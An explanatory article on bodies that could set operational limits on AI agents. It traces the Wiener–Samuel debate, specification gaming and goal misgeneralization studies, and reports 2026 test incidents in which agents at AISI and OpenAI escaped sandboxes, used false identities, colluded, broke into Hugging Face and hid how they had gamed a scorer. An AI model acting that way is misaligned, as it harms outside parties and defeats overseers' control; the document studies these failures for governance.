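# Institutional bodies for setting operational limits on AI systems

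## What an operational limit is and who can set one

An operational limit on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a rule on what the system may do, or on where and under what conditions it may run. For example, a company can let an AI system read its invoices and draft a payment to a supplier, but forbid it to send the money until an employee has approved the draft. The rule would be the same whatever the system's design. The term does not cover rules on how companies build a system, such as a requirement to strip personal data from their training material.

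Most of these choices now rest with the developer, the company that trains the underlying AI model, and the deployer, the company that puts the resulting system to use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, managing AI risks is still largely voluntary, although a few legal regimes have begun to require parts of it. A recurring proposal would move some of these decisions to a standing body of experts, a permanent institution with continuing duties that would decide what AI systems may do and on what terms.

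Even the payment rule can be more or less strict. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes some payment services that ask the customer to confirm what the AI system proposes, and others that provide a pre-funded wallet from which the system can spend without approval up to a cap. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy such systems. It includes settings in between, such as one in which a person approves only payments above a set amount, and one in which nobody approves payments but an audit may follow. Someone has to choose the setting, and the right choice depends on facts that take work to establish, such as how often the system errs and whether the bank can reverse a payment.

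Limits also differ in what they restrict. Some restrict actions, such as the payment rule or a rule that a system may read a customer database but not change it. A limit on uses restricts the purposes a system may serve. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human input, for example, would still allow similar image-recognition software to be used to find disaster survivors. A limit on capabilities applies once a system can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has asked it to. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards before releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that kind of help. A limit on operating conditions restricts the system's surroundings, for example by requiring it to run code only in a sandbox, a closed environment from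 which it cannot affect anything else.

### Models, tools and agents

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Developers set these weights through training rather than writing out the model's behaviour line by line. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises outputs based on people's preferences or on checks by a program, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

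An inspector reading the code will therefore not find a line that determines how the model treats payments. The model's behavior depends on what its training rewarded, which may differ from what the developer intended. People disagree about whether such a system can come to pursue goals that nobody intended.

By itself, a model only produces outputs such as text. Developers turn it into an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a task, by adding software that carries out the model's requests. IMDA notes that there is no consensus on how to define an agent, but agents work in fairly similar ways. In simplified form, the payment case starts when an employee types in the task. The model generates a plan and a request to open the invoice file. The software opens the file and passes the contents back to the model, which generates a draft payment. The software can then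 either send the money or stop and show the draft to a person. The cycle repeats for the next invoice.

IMDA separates two properties of an agent that a limit can target. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends mainly on its tools and their permissions. Its autonomy is how far it can decide how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Removing an agent's payment tool narrows its action-space, while requiring approval for payments reduces its autonomy. A plain-language instruction never to send money is weaker than either, since it works only as long as the model complies. Some agents operate a computer and browser by clicking and typing, as a person would, so they may have no separate payment tool to remove.

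The broader the task, the more the deployer leaves unsaid. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who instructs an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The user has not said whether this authorises the agent to use any platform or pass work to other agents, or whether and how often it must come back for consent.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small trial in which the developer Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as supervisor. Results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the system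 lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A minimum price and a list of permitted goods would probably have prevented much of this, and neither requires understanding what went on inside the model. Because the sums were trivial and the setting was friendly, the trial is better evidence that agents fail in odd ways than that their failures are serious.

### What a body can do

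An institution that deals with operational limits can have anything from a purely advisory role to the power to shut a system down. It can do one or more of the following:

- It can advise. Nobody has to follow the advice, though it may influence what companies regard as normal care. IMDA is a government agency, but its framework for agents is guidance of this sort.
- It can set standards, which means writing down the test that a system has to pass. Some standards are voluntary, such as the cybersecurity framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology first issued in 2014. Others bind because a law refers to them.
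- It can grant permits. A permit is permission to operate, given in advance and subject to conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this power over medicines, which companies cannot sell without its approval.
- It can inspect, by examining records, running its own tests or visiting the developer.
- It can issue a stop order, a binding instruction to suspend or restrict a system.
- It can hear appeals, from a company whose application has failed or from people whom a decision affects. Legal systems often give this job to a court or separate tribunal, so that nobody reviews their own decision.

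These functions depend on one another. A body that issues permits without inspections has to rely on what applicants tell it, and a body with the power to stop systems can make little use of that power if it doesn't know what the systems are doing.

A standing body is permanent, so a commission that reports once and dissolves, like the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, does not qualify, however expert its members are. Permanence matters for supervising AI agents because they keep changing after release, as developers update them and deployers connect them to new tools and data. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that systems have stable risks and clear boundaries when they are deployed, and that agents fit neither assumption well. They also argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to intervene. These arguments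 support continuing supervision but do not by themselves establish that a new institution should provide it.

Expertise is harder to define. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by the American attorney Matthew Scherer, divides it into two parts: staff who already know the industry, and a mission narrow enough that they can work on it full time. Scherer draws on James Landis, a former dean of Harvard Law School, who argued in 1938 that expertness "springs only from that continuity of interest", the ability to spend every week of the year on one problem. On this view, a body's expertise depends partly on its being permanent.

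But Scherer also acknowledges that the argument may fail for AI. The people who understand a young technology are often the ones building it, and private firms can outbid a regulator for them. The dominant approach to AI research had also changed repeatedly over six decades, so specialists in today's systems may misjudge tomorrow's. Someone with long experience in computer vision, for example, may not be qualified to assess a language system. Scherer thinks these problems can be overcome, and every employer faces some version of them. Still, they are more serious for a body that claims authority because of its expertise.

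### Scherer's agency and the Etzionis' guardians

Scherer's article contains an early and fairly detailed design for such a body, based on a comparison of legislatures, courts and agencies. Legislatures have democratic legitimacy but little technical knowledge. Courts are good at establishing the facts of a single case, but they must wait until harm has occurred and somebody sues. Agencies can specialise, investigate on their own initiative and make rules in advance. However, their independence distances them from voters, and US rulemaking is slow enough that a product may be obsolete before the rule for it takes effect. Scherer therefore proposes that the legislature pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act setting out the purposes of regulation, that a new agency judge the safety of particular systems, and that courts settle claims for damages.

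A Board of Governors, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval, would make the agency's rules, and a specialist staff would certify systems. A developer seeking a certificate would first test its system in a closed environment. The rules might bar tests on networked computers or on machines able to move physical objects. The developer would then hand over the complete source code, the test results and anything else relevant to safety, and the agency would run its own tests. The standards might cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals with human interests, and the means of keeping the system under human control.

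The agency could set operational limits by certifying a system only for certain settings, or only in combination with certain safety procedures. A company with a certificate for road vehicles would have to apply again, through a faster process, before using the system in aircraft.

The agency could not ban anything. A company could lawfully sell an uncertified system, but it would face strict liability, meaning it would pay for harm even if it had taken every care. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any firm in the chain, from designer to operator. A victim harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If a seller or user had modified the system, a court would determine at what point it stopped matching the certified version, and the firms responsible from that point on would lose their protection.

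Scherer chose this arrangement because he feared that a power to ban would stifle innovation. But the incentive is weak for a firm that is unlikely to be sued or unable to pay. He provides a compensation fund in case every firm behind a certified system is insolvent, but money cannot undo a catastrophe. He concedes that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, approval on the FDA's model might be necessary. The list of documents is also outdated, because source code reveals little about a model whose behaviour depends on billions of trained weights. An agency today would have to rely much more on tests.

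In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni (2017) mention Scherer's proposal but regard regulating AI in general as misguided, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ by field. They also expect broad restrictions to cause deaths and financial losses, since AI has already improved cancer detection and air safety. They doubt the deeper fear about AI because they think machines, however smart, "have no goals or motivations of their own".

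They nonetheless favour limits on some applications, above all weapons. They distinguish weapons that need a human command to fire, weapons that can fire on their own but a human can override, and weapons that operate with no human input. They suggest that states should explore a ban on at least the last group. The nations of the world would set this limit by agreement, with no expert agency involved.

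The Etzionis propose "AI Guardians" for smart technologies in general. These are oversight programs that keep other AI systems within set parameters. A guardian would prevent a weapon from attacking a school or a mosque, and would hold a driverless car to the speed limit even if the car had learned from other traffic to go faster. The Etzionis want software to do this because human supervisors are too slow to stop a weapon when a child runs into the target area, and because the systems are too opaque for people to follow unaided. Humans would keep the final authority, including the power to switch off both the guardians and the systems they oversee, or to let a car speed when a passenger is seriously ill.

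It is much less clear who would choose the parameters. The essay's examples take them from rules set by existing authorities, namely the US military's list of forbidden targets and traffic law. This works where such rules exist, but often nobody has written them for an agent that books travel, moves money and writes software. The only new expert institution the Etzionis propose is a Cyber Age Commission, modeled on the 9/11 Commission. It would study job losses, hold hearings and suggest responses, but would have no authority over any AI system.

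The speeding car also fits poorly with their claim about motives. On their account, the car has no desires, yet it still learns to do what its designers did not intend. So one can reject the idea that machines have desires and still think limits are needed.

Any case for a standing body has to establish first whether operational limits are needed, and for which systems. If AI systems reliably did what their makers and users meant, the law on negligence and misuse might be enough. Even where limits are needed, a committee may be the wrong body to set them, so the case also has to show that it could set them well. It would have to attract people who understand the systems, get access to the evidence, act before a system has changed again, and resist regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it regulates.

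## Do AI systems only follow their programming?

In 1960, the journal *Science* published two opposing answers to this question. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that machines able to learn could escape their makers' control. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener cited as evidence, replied that a machine does only what people program it to do. Much of the current debate about AI agents repeats this disagreement, and people who agree with Samuel will probably see less need for special limits on what AI systems may do.

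In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. A sceptical essayist in The American Scholar uses nearly the same words as a heading, and argues that a computer is valuable precisely because it cannot think and instead stores people's thoughts in a form that a machine can run. Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He reported that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from his instructions. He also suggested building a simple machine and training it with rewards and punishments, and he expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

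### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked a popular assumption: that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. A machine can learn. A checkers program can go over the record of past games and change how much weight it gives to features such as the number of pieces or their freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of this it beats the person who programmed it.
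2. Its designer then no longer has a working understanding of how it reaches many of its decisions.
3. Machines act faster than people. People may be able to understand any machine in the end, but by then the machine may have finished its task.
4. A machine pursues whatever measure of success people give it, and that may not be what they want.
5. So before people start a machine that they cannot stop in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

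Wiener's example of a badly chosen measure is a bottle factory. If the owner programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In his military example, a machine has to be trained on war games because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from the country's goals, the machine may find a policy that wins on points and destroys the country.

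Samuel's reply appeared that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the heart of his reasoning:

1. A machine has no will and does not work by magic.
2. Nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction.
3. What look like the machine's intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer laid down.
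4. The machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
5. Anyone who denies this must believe in magic, or else believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel did not soften his view later. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments he sent to a professor in Pittsburgh, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's late worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He much preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener wrote that the machine's dangers do not come from any will of its own and merely embody human "stupidities and shortcomings".

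But Wiener could have repeated that sentence in 1960. The bottle factory in his example has no will of its own, but its owner's mistake still ruins him. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a newspaper article Wiener drafted in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask for, not what they ought to ask for. So the two men largely agreed about how machines work but disagreed about whether people can foresee the results of their requests.

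Samuel concedes that a machine may show subsidiary intentions, derived by rule from the programmer's. Such a rule can produce intentions that the programmer never considered, and a checkers program that beats its author more or less has to do so. Samuel also presents a false choice between magic and the illusion of will, since someone can believe that machines, and even people, are wholly mechanical and still doubt that a programmer foresaw a particular move.

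Samuel's case is stronger on other points. Wiener compared machines to slaves and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but his evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The checkers program got better at checkers, and nothing suggests that it resisted anyone. Freethink also points out that Wiener's prophecies did not come true, which is fair for his forecast of mass unemployment. But his argument about badly chosen purposes was conditional, so the passing of time does not count against it.

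### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that an AI system only follows its programming may mean any of three things. The execution claim is that the system runs its code and does nothing else. The specification claim is that it does what its makers specified. The purpose claim is that it has no purposes except the ones people gave it. Samuel switches between all three in his reply, and many people today do the same, but evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

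Everything that a model or an agent does results from software running as written, even in an alarming incident. But this rules out very little, because the same software could run a model that always asks for approval before it pays an invoice and a model that wires the money to a stranger. The two models would differ only in their trained weights.

The specification claim is harder to judge because "specified" is ambiguous. Developers specify the training data and the reward, but not what the system should do in every situation. The reward may be a poor measure of what they want. Even if it is a good measure, the system may learn to pursue something that only happened to accompany high scores during training.

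A poor measure leads to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, describes a well-known case. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Like the bottle factory in Wiener's example, but on a smaller scale, the agent did what its measure of success specified in the narrowest sense.

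That agent is now ten years old and could only play one game, but current models do something similar with software. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered programming problems so that the automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions. On one set of these problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The rate depended on the wording of the prompt and the model's access to the tests, so it is not a fixed trait of the model. Still, a capable model that can read both the instructions and the tests will sometimes disregard the instructions to pass the tests.

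### The coin and the wall

A system can also go wrong when its reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

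The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin. On the training levels, however, a rule that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin always produces the same score as one that gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. The training algorithm adjusts the agent according to its score, so more training on these levels cannot favour one rule over the other. Which behaviour the agent learns then depends on which is easier, and going right seems easier than looking for a coin.

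If the coin is in the middle of a level, an agent that runs past it to the wall earns 0 under the designers' rule and 10 under the other one. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. An agent that could not cope with unfamiliar levels would have died or got stuck. The agent's behavior is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

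Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to test whether the agent was simply going right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and the results favoured "go right". They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their trained agent missed it slightly less often. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), made a cruder comparison with an agent that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and the researchers thought that even this might be because it avoided monsters and lava.

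The fix was simple once people knew what was wrong. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but scattered the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level. Agents trained this way learned to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues define "goal" without referring to desire. Their definition compares two probabilities for a record τ of what the system did. The first, p_agent(τ), is the probability of τ if the system were an agent maximising some reward, averaged over the possible rewards. The second, p_device(τ), is the probability of τ if the system were a device following some fixed procedure, averaged over the possible procedures. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average over such records, p_agent(τ)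 > p_device(τ). Informally, "it is trying to reach the right-hand end" explains the behaviour better than "it is carrying out a routine". The result depends on how likely each reward and procedure was assumed to be at the start. The researchers did the full calculation for a small grid world, but for larger systems it can be impossible in practice.

By this standard, the purpose claim is false of the CoinRun agent. The agent had an unintended goal, meaning that its behaviour consistently steered towards an outcome its designers did not want. If "purpose" means something that the system consciously wants, the experiment is not evidence for or against the claim.

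A follower of Samuel could answer that people did give the agent its purpose, by always putting the coin on the right. This is true, but it only helps designers who notice the coincidence in time. The coincidence is easy to spot in CoinRun but harder to spot in another of the experiments, where the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned the colour and not the shape. No one could have predicted this from the reward alone. The training data of a modern language model must contain far more coincidences than anyone could list.

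These experiments are also dated. The agents were small networks that saw only a game's screen and could not take instructions in words. The experiments show that goal misgeneralization happens, but not how often it happens in models that can read and discuss what people want from them.

### The UK test of July 2026

Far more capable agents took part in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this routine test went wrong. The institute wanted to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6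 Sol.

The test conditions differed from ordinary use. The agents worked inside a sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

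In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour.

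Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) presented the same finding as the agents "simply doing what they were told". Both descriptions are partly right, because the agents worked on the task that AISI had set but used means that AISI had not approved and did not want. Samuel could have called the use of these means subsidiary intentions. The final aim seems to have been the one people assigned, so the incident is fairly consistent with the purpose claim and is not clear evidence of goal misgeneralization. It counts strongly against the specification claim, unless an instruction to solve a puzzle also specifies everything that might help.

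It is hard to judge how far the test's results apply to AI agents in general. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the task's intended scope. This probably made the behaviour worse, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the behaviour also occurred in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages on the internet that later agents found and used. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real, or to what extent it thought the situation was fictional. Other incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported that summer, including a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, make it less likely that this one was a fluke, but they also arose in testing.

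### The argument from human responsibility

People attributed these events to different actors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, wrote for *Scientific American* under a headline about agents that had gone "rogue" again. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, instead wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running an evaluation.

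Many sceptics would say that Willison's sentence has the right subject. A company that says its system went rogue is treating something it built and chose to run as a third party. James Lewis makes this case in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He observes that nobody says a Tesla went rogue when it fails to recognise a stop sign, and he sees an AI agent as no different. Machines have instructions, he argues, and a machine would have intent only if it independently decided to serve its own interests, which he says has not happened. In his view, talk of rogue AI shifts liability from the programmer to the program and distracts from the ordinary weaknesses that let attackers in, such as poor authentication and unpatched software.

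Lewis writes as if people programmed these systems by hand. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, makes a stronger version of the argument that accounts for learning. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she argues that machine learning automates part of the design process, but the result is still a designed product. People choose the algorithm and the training data, decide how to test the system, and decide when it is good enough to release. They can document each of these decisions, and the law can treat a failure to do so as negligence. She thinks it matters little that nobody fully understands the trained system. Auditors don't need to know how the brain cells of a company's employees work, and regulators of cyclists don't need to know the physics of torque. Testers can vary the inputs of even an opaque system and record how its outputs change.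 In her view, societies decide where responsibility lies, and no fact of biology or computer science determines where human responsibility has to end.

In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio used the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the mistake of talking about AI in a way that hides the people involved at every stage. The writer Eryk Salvaggio finds this blindness in official definitions of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). He shows that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote in 2019 that AI systems act on "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision mentions only "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act kept that phrase but restored a statement that the systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific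 panel described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or anyone who designs the systems. Salvaggio also suspects that warnings about all-powerful machines are free advertising for the companies that sell them.

Other critics have questioned the evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming by AI systems (covertly pursuing goals their makers do not share) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers saw human traits in their animals too readily, relied on striking anecdotes, and had no firm theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and his colleagues warned that studies of AI are repeating these mistakes. The warning came from inside the field, as Summerfield and several of his co-authors worked at AISI.

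Much of this is right, and people who worry about unintended goals can accept most of it. The July test supports the sceptics on responsibility. Of the causes AISI lists, only the agent's persistence concerns the agent itself. The others are decisions or oversights by AISI: faulty prompts, open internet access, no monitoring built for the test, and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. If a victim had suffered a loss, the agent's having a goal would have been no reason to excuse the institute.

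But the people responsible for an AI system still need to predict what it will do. Lewis traces AI's mistakes to coding errors or to missing rules about how to write code, which is hard to reconcile with CoinRun. The game, the reward and the learning algorithm all worked as intended, so a search for a faulty line of code would have found nothing. Bryson's account fits this case better because she counts the choice of training data as a design decision. Even so, a complete record of the training would only have shown that the coin was on the right in every level. To see the danger, a reader would have needed to ask what else an agent might learn from such levels.

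The same experiment partly justifies the definitions. Saying that the agent pursued a "human-defined" objective would have been wrong, or at least misleading, so the OECD had a reason to drop the phrase. But neither the OECD nor the UN panel needed to leave people out of its definition. A definition could state that developers train these systems and that the resulting objectives may differ from the ones the developers intended.

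Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of the evidence applies more strongly to the AISI incident than to CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues varied one feature of the game, compared the results with a baseline and tested a rival explanation. AISI set out to compare two cyber ranges, not to study deception, and most of its findings come from a single episode. The runs with working prompts act as a rough control, but they do not show what the agent would have done if told to leave outsiders alone. The obvious next experiment would be to give it that instruction.

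### What the answer changes for a limit-setting body

If the sceptics are right, a body that sets operational limits should concentrate on people and procedures. It would write standards for training, testing and record-keeping. As Bryson suggests, it could check compliance before licensing a product, after a complaint and during routine inspections. Lewis also favours safety standards, because they would let people measure errors and assign liability. The body would employ mainly engineers and auditors. It might not need to be new, since Bryson prefers to change the law as little as possible and make the technology comply with it.

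If unintended goals are a serious risk, good records and a clean test are not enough. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin on the right. A permit would therefore have to specify the test conditions, and a deployer would have to retest the system before using it in different ones. The agency in Scherer's proposal would work a little like this, because a certificate for road vehicles would not cover aircraft. The body would also need staff who can guess what a system might have learned in place of the intended goal and design a test to distinguish the two, which is closer to research than to auditing.

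Langosco and colleagues mention a worse possibility, that a highly capable system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down, because a shutdown would stop it from reaching the goal. It would then look safer in tests than it is, and a stop order could come too late. The agents that ran past coins are not evidence of this. The deception in the July test is closer, but it served a task that people had set, and AISI did not see the agents try to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

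Many limits make sense whichever theory of machine purposes is right. This is true of the measures AISI is adding in response to the incident: finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that an agent can solve each task in the intended way. The case for them is that an agent tried to do something harmful that competent people had not foreseen. Wiener's point about speed strengthens that case. If an agent can act faster than its supervisors can understand what it is doing, the limits have to be in place before it starts.

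The dispute does affect how strict a limit should be. On Lewis's view, the natural remedy for July's failure is better instructions, including one to leave outsiders alone. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its bounds, which points to barriers that work whatever the model does. But barriers have drawbacks. AISI had given its agents internet access because a closed test may understate what an attacker could achieve, and a company that cuts off its agents loses some of the work they could have done. A body that expects only engineering errors can reasonably accept more risk here than one that expects capable systems to pursue the wrong thing.

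AISI is a permanent institution with specialist staff, but by its own account it did not reassess the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models.

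## Limits set by the developer at OpenAI in 2026

Earlier that July, a test at OpenAI had gone wrong in much the same way, with worse results. AI agents running on the company's computers left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI alone had decided what the agents could do. It also led the investigation, rewrote its rules and decided when to resume. The incident is therefore a good test of the argument that developers should set operational limits themselves.

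### The rules of the test

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a routine measurement of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must write a working attack on a piece of software with a known weakness. The agents therefore had permission to attack only their assigned target.

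OpenAI meant to keep each agent in its own sandbox, cut off from the internet and the other agents. It let agents install software packages through a shared internal service. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off their cyber classifiers, as AISI did, and gave some agents far longer to reason than its products allow. The network rules were stricter for some kinds of work than others. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

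The ban on internet access depended on the shared service, and the agents found weaknesses in that service that its maker had not known about. Many of the agents also had no legitimate way to succeed at the test. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's trials, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

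### Who noticed, and who stopped it

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the break-in. These are the main decisions, as the company reported them:

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
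| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and agents turned out to have administrator control of it | Responders took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service was running with tighter restrictions | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
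| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 25 July | The investigation had linked the research model to most of the attack | OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model |

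The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the tests restarted. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI gave its order to stop six days after it ended. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, contained it and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

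Around 26 May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The responders on 27 June also knew about a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know in early July that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

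OpenAI had written rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which has chapters on who is responsible for managing risk and on how to sort and investigate critical incidents. The problem seems to have been that agents colluding in a test did not look like a normal security or safety incident. OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviours require escalation and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

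One of OpenAI's new rules, which could matter more than the rest, lets the staff on duty end an experiment when the most severe alerts go out. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the experiment. This reverses the default that applied in June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test.

The rule depends on alerts that go off in time. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training and testing job in which models used tools. The company says its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim deserves some caution because the company made it after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

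### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. According to their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

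The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the fake answers would have passed.

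According to METR, agents that already had the answers attacked another company to disguise how they had got them. If OpenAI's description were complete, hiding the answers better might be enough to prevent a repeat, but on METR's account the remedy has to cover more than that. This is true whether or not the disguise counts as a goal of the agents' own, which people can disagree about.

The incident also somewhat weakens James Lewis's view that better instructions are the natural remedy, because METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. But OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Since OpenAI changed the instructions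 and the software together, it is unclear which caused the drop. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

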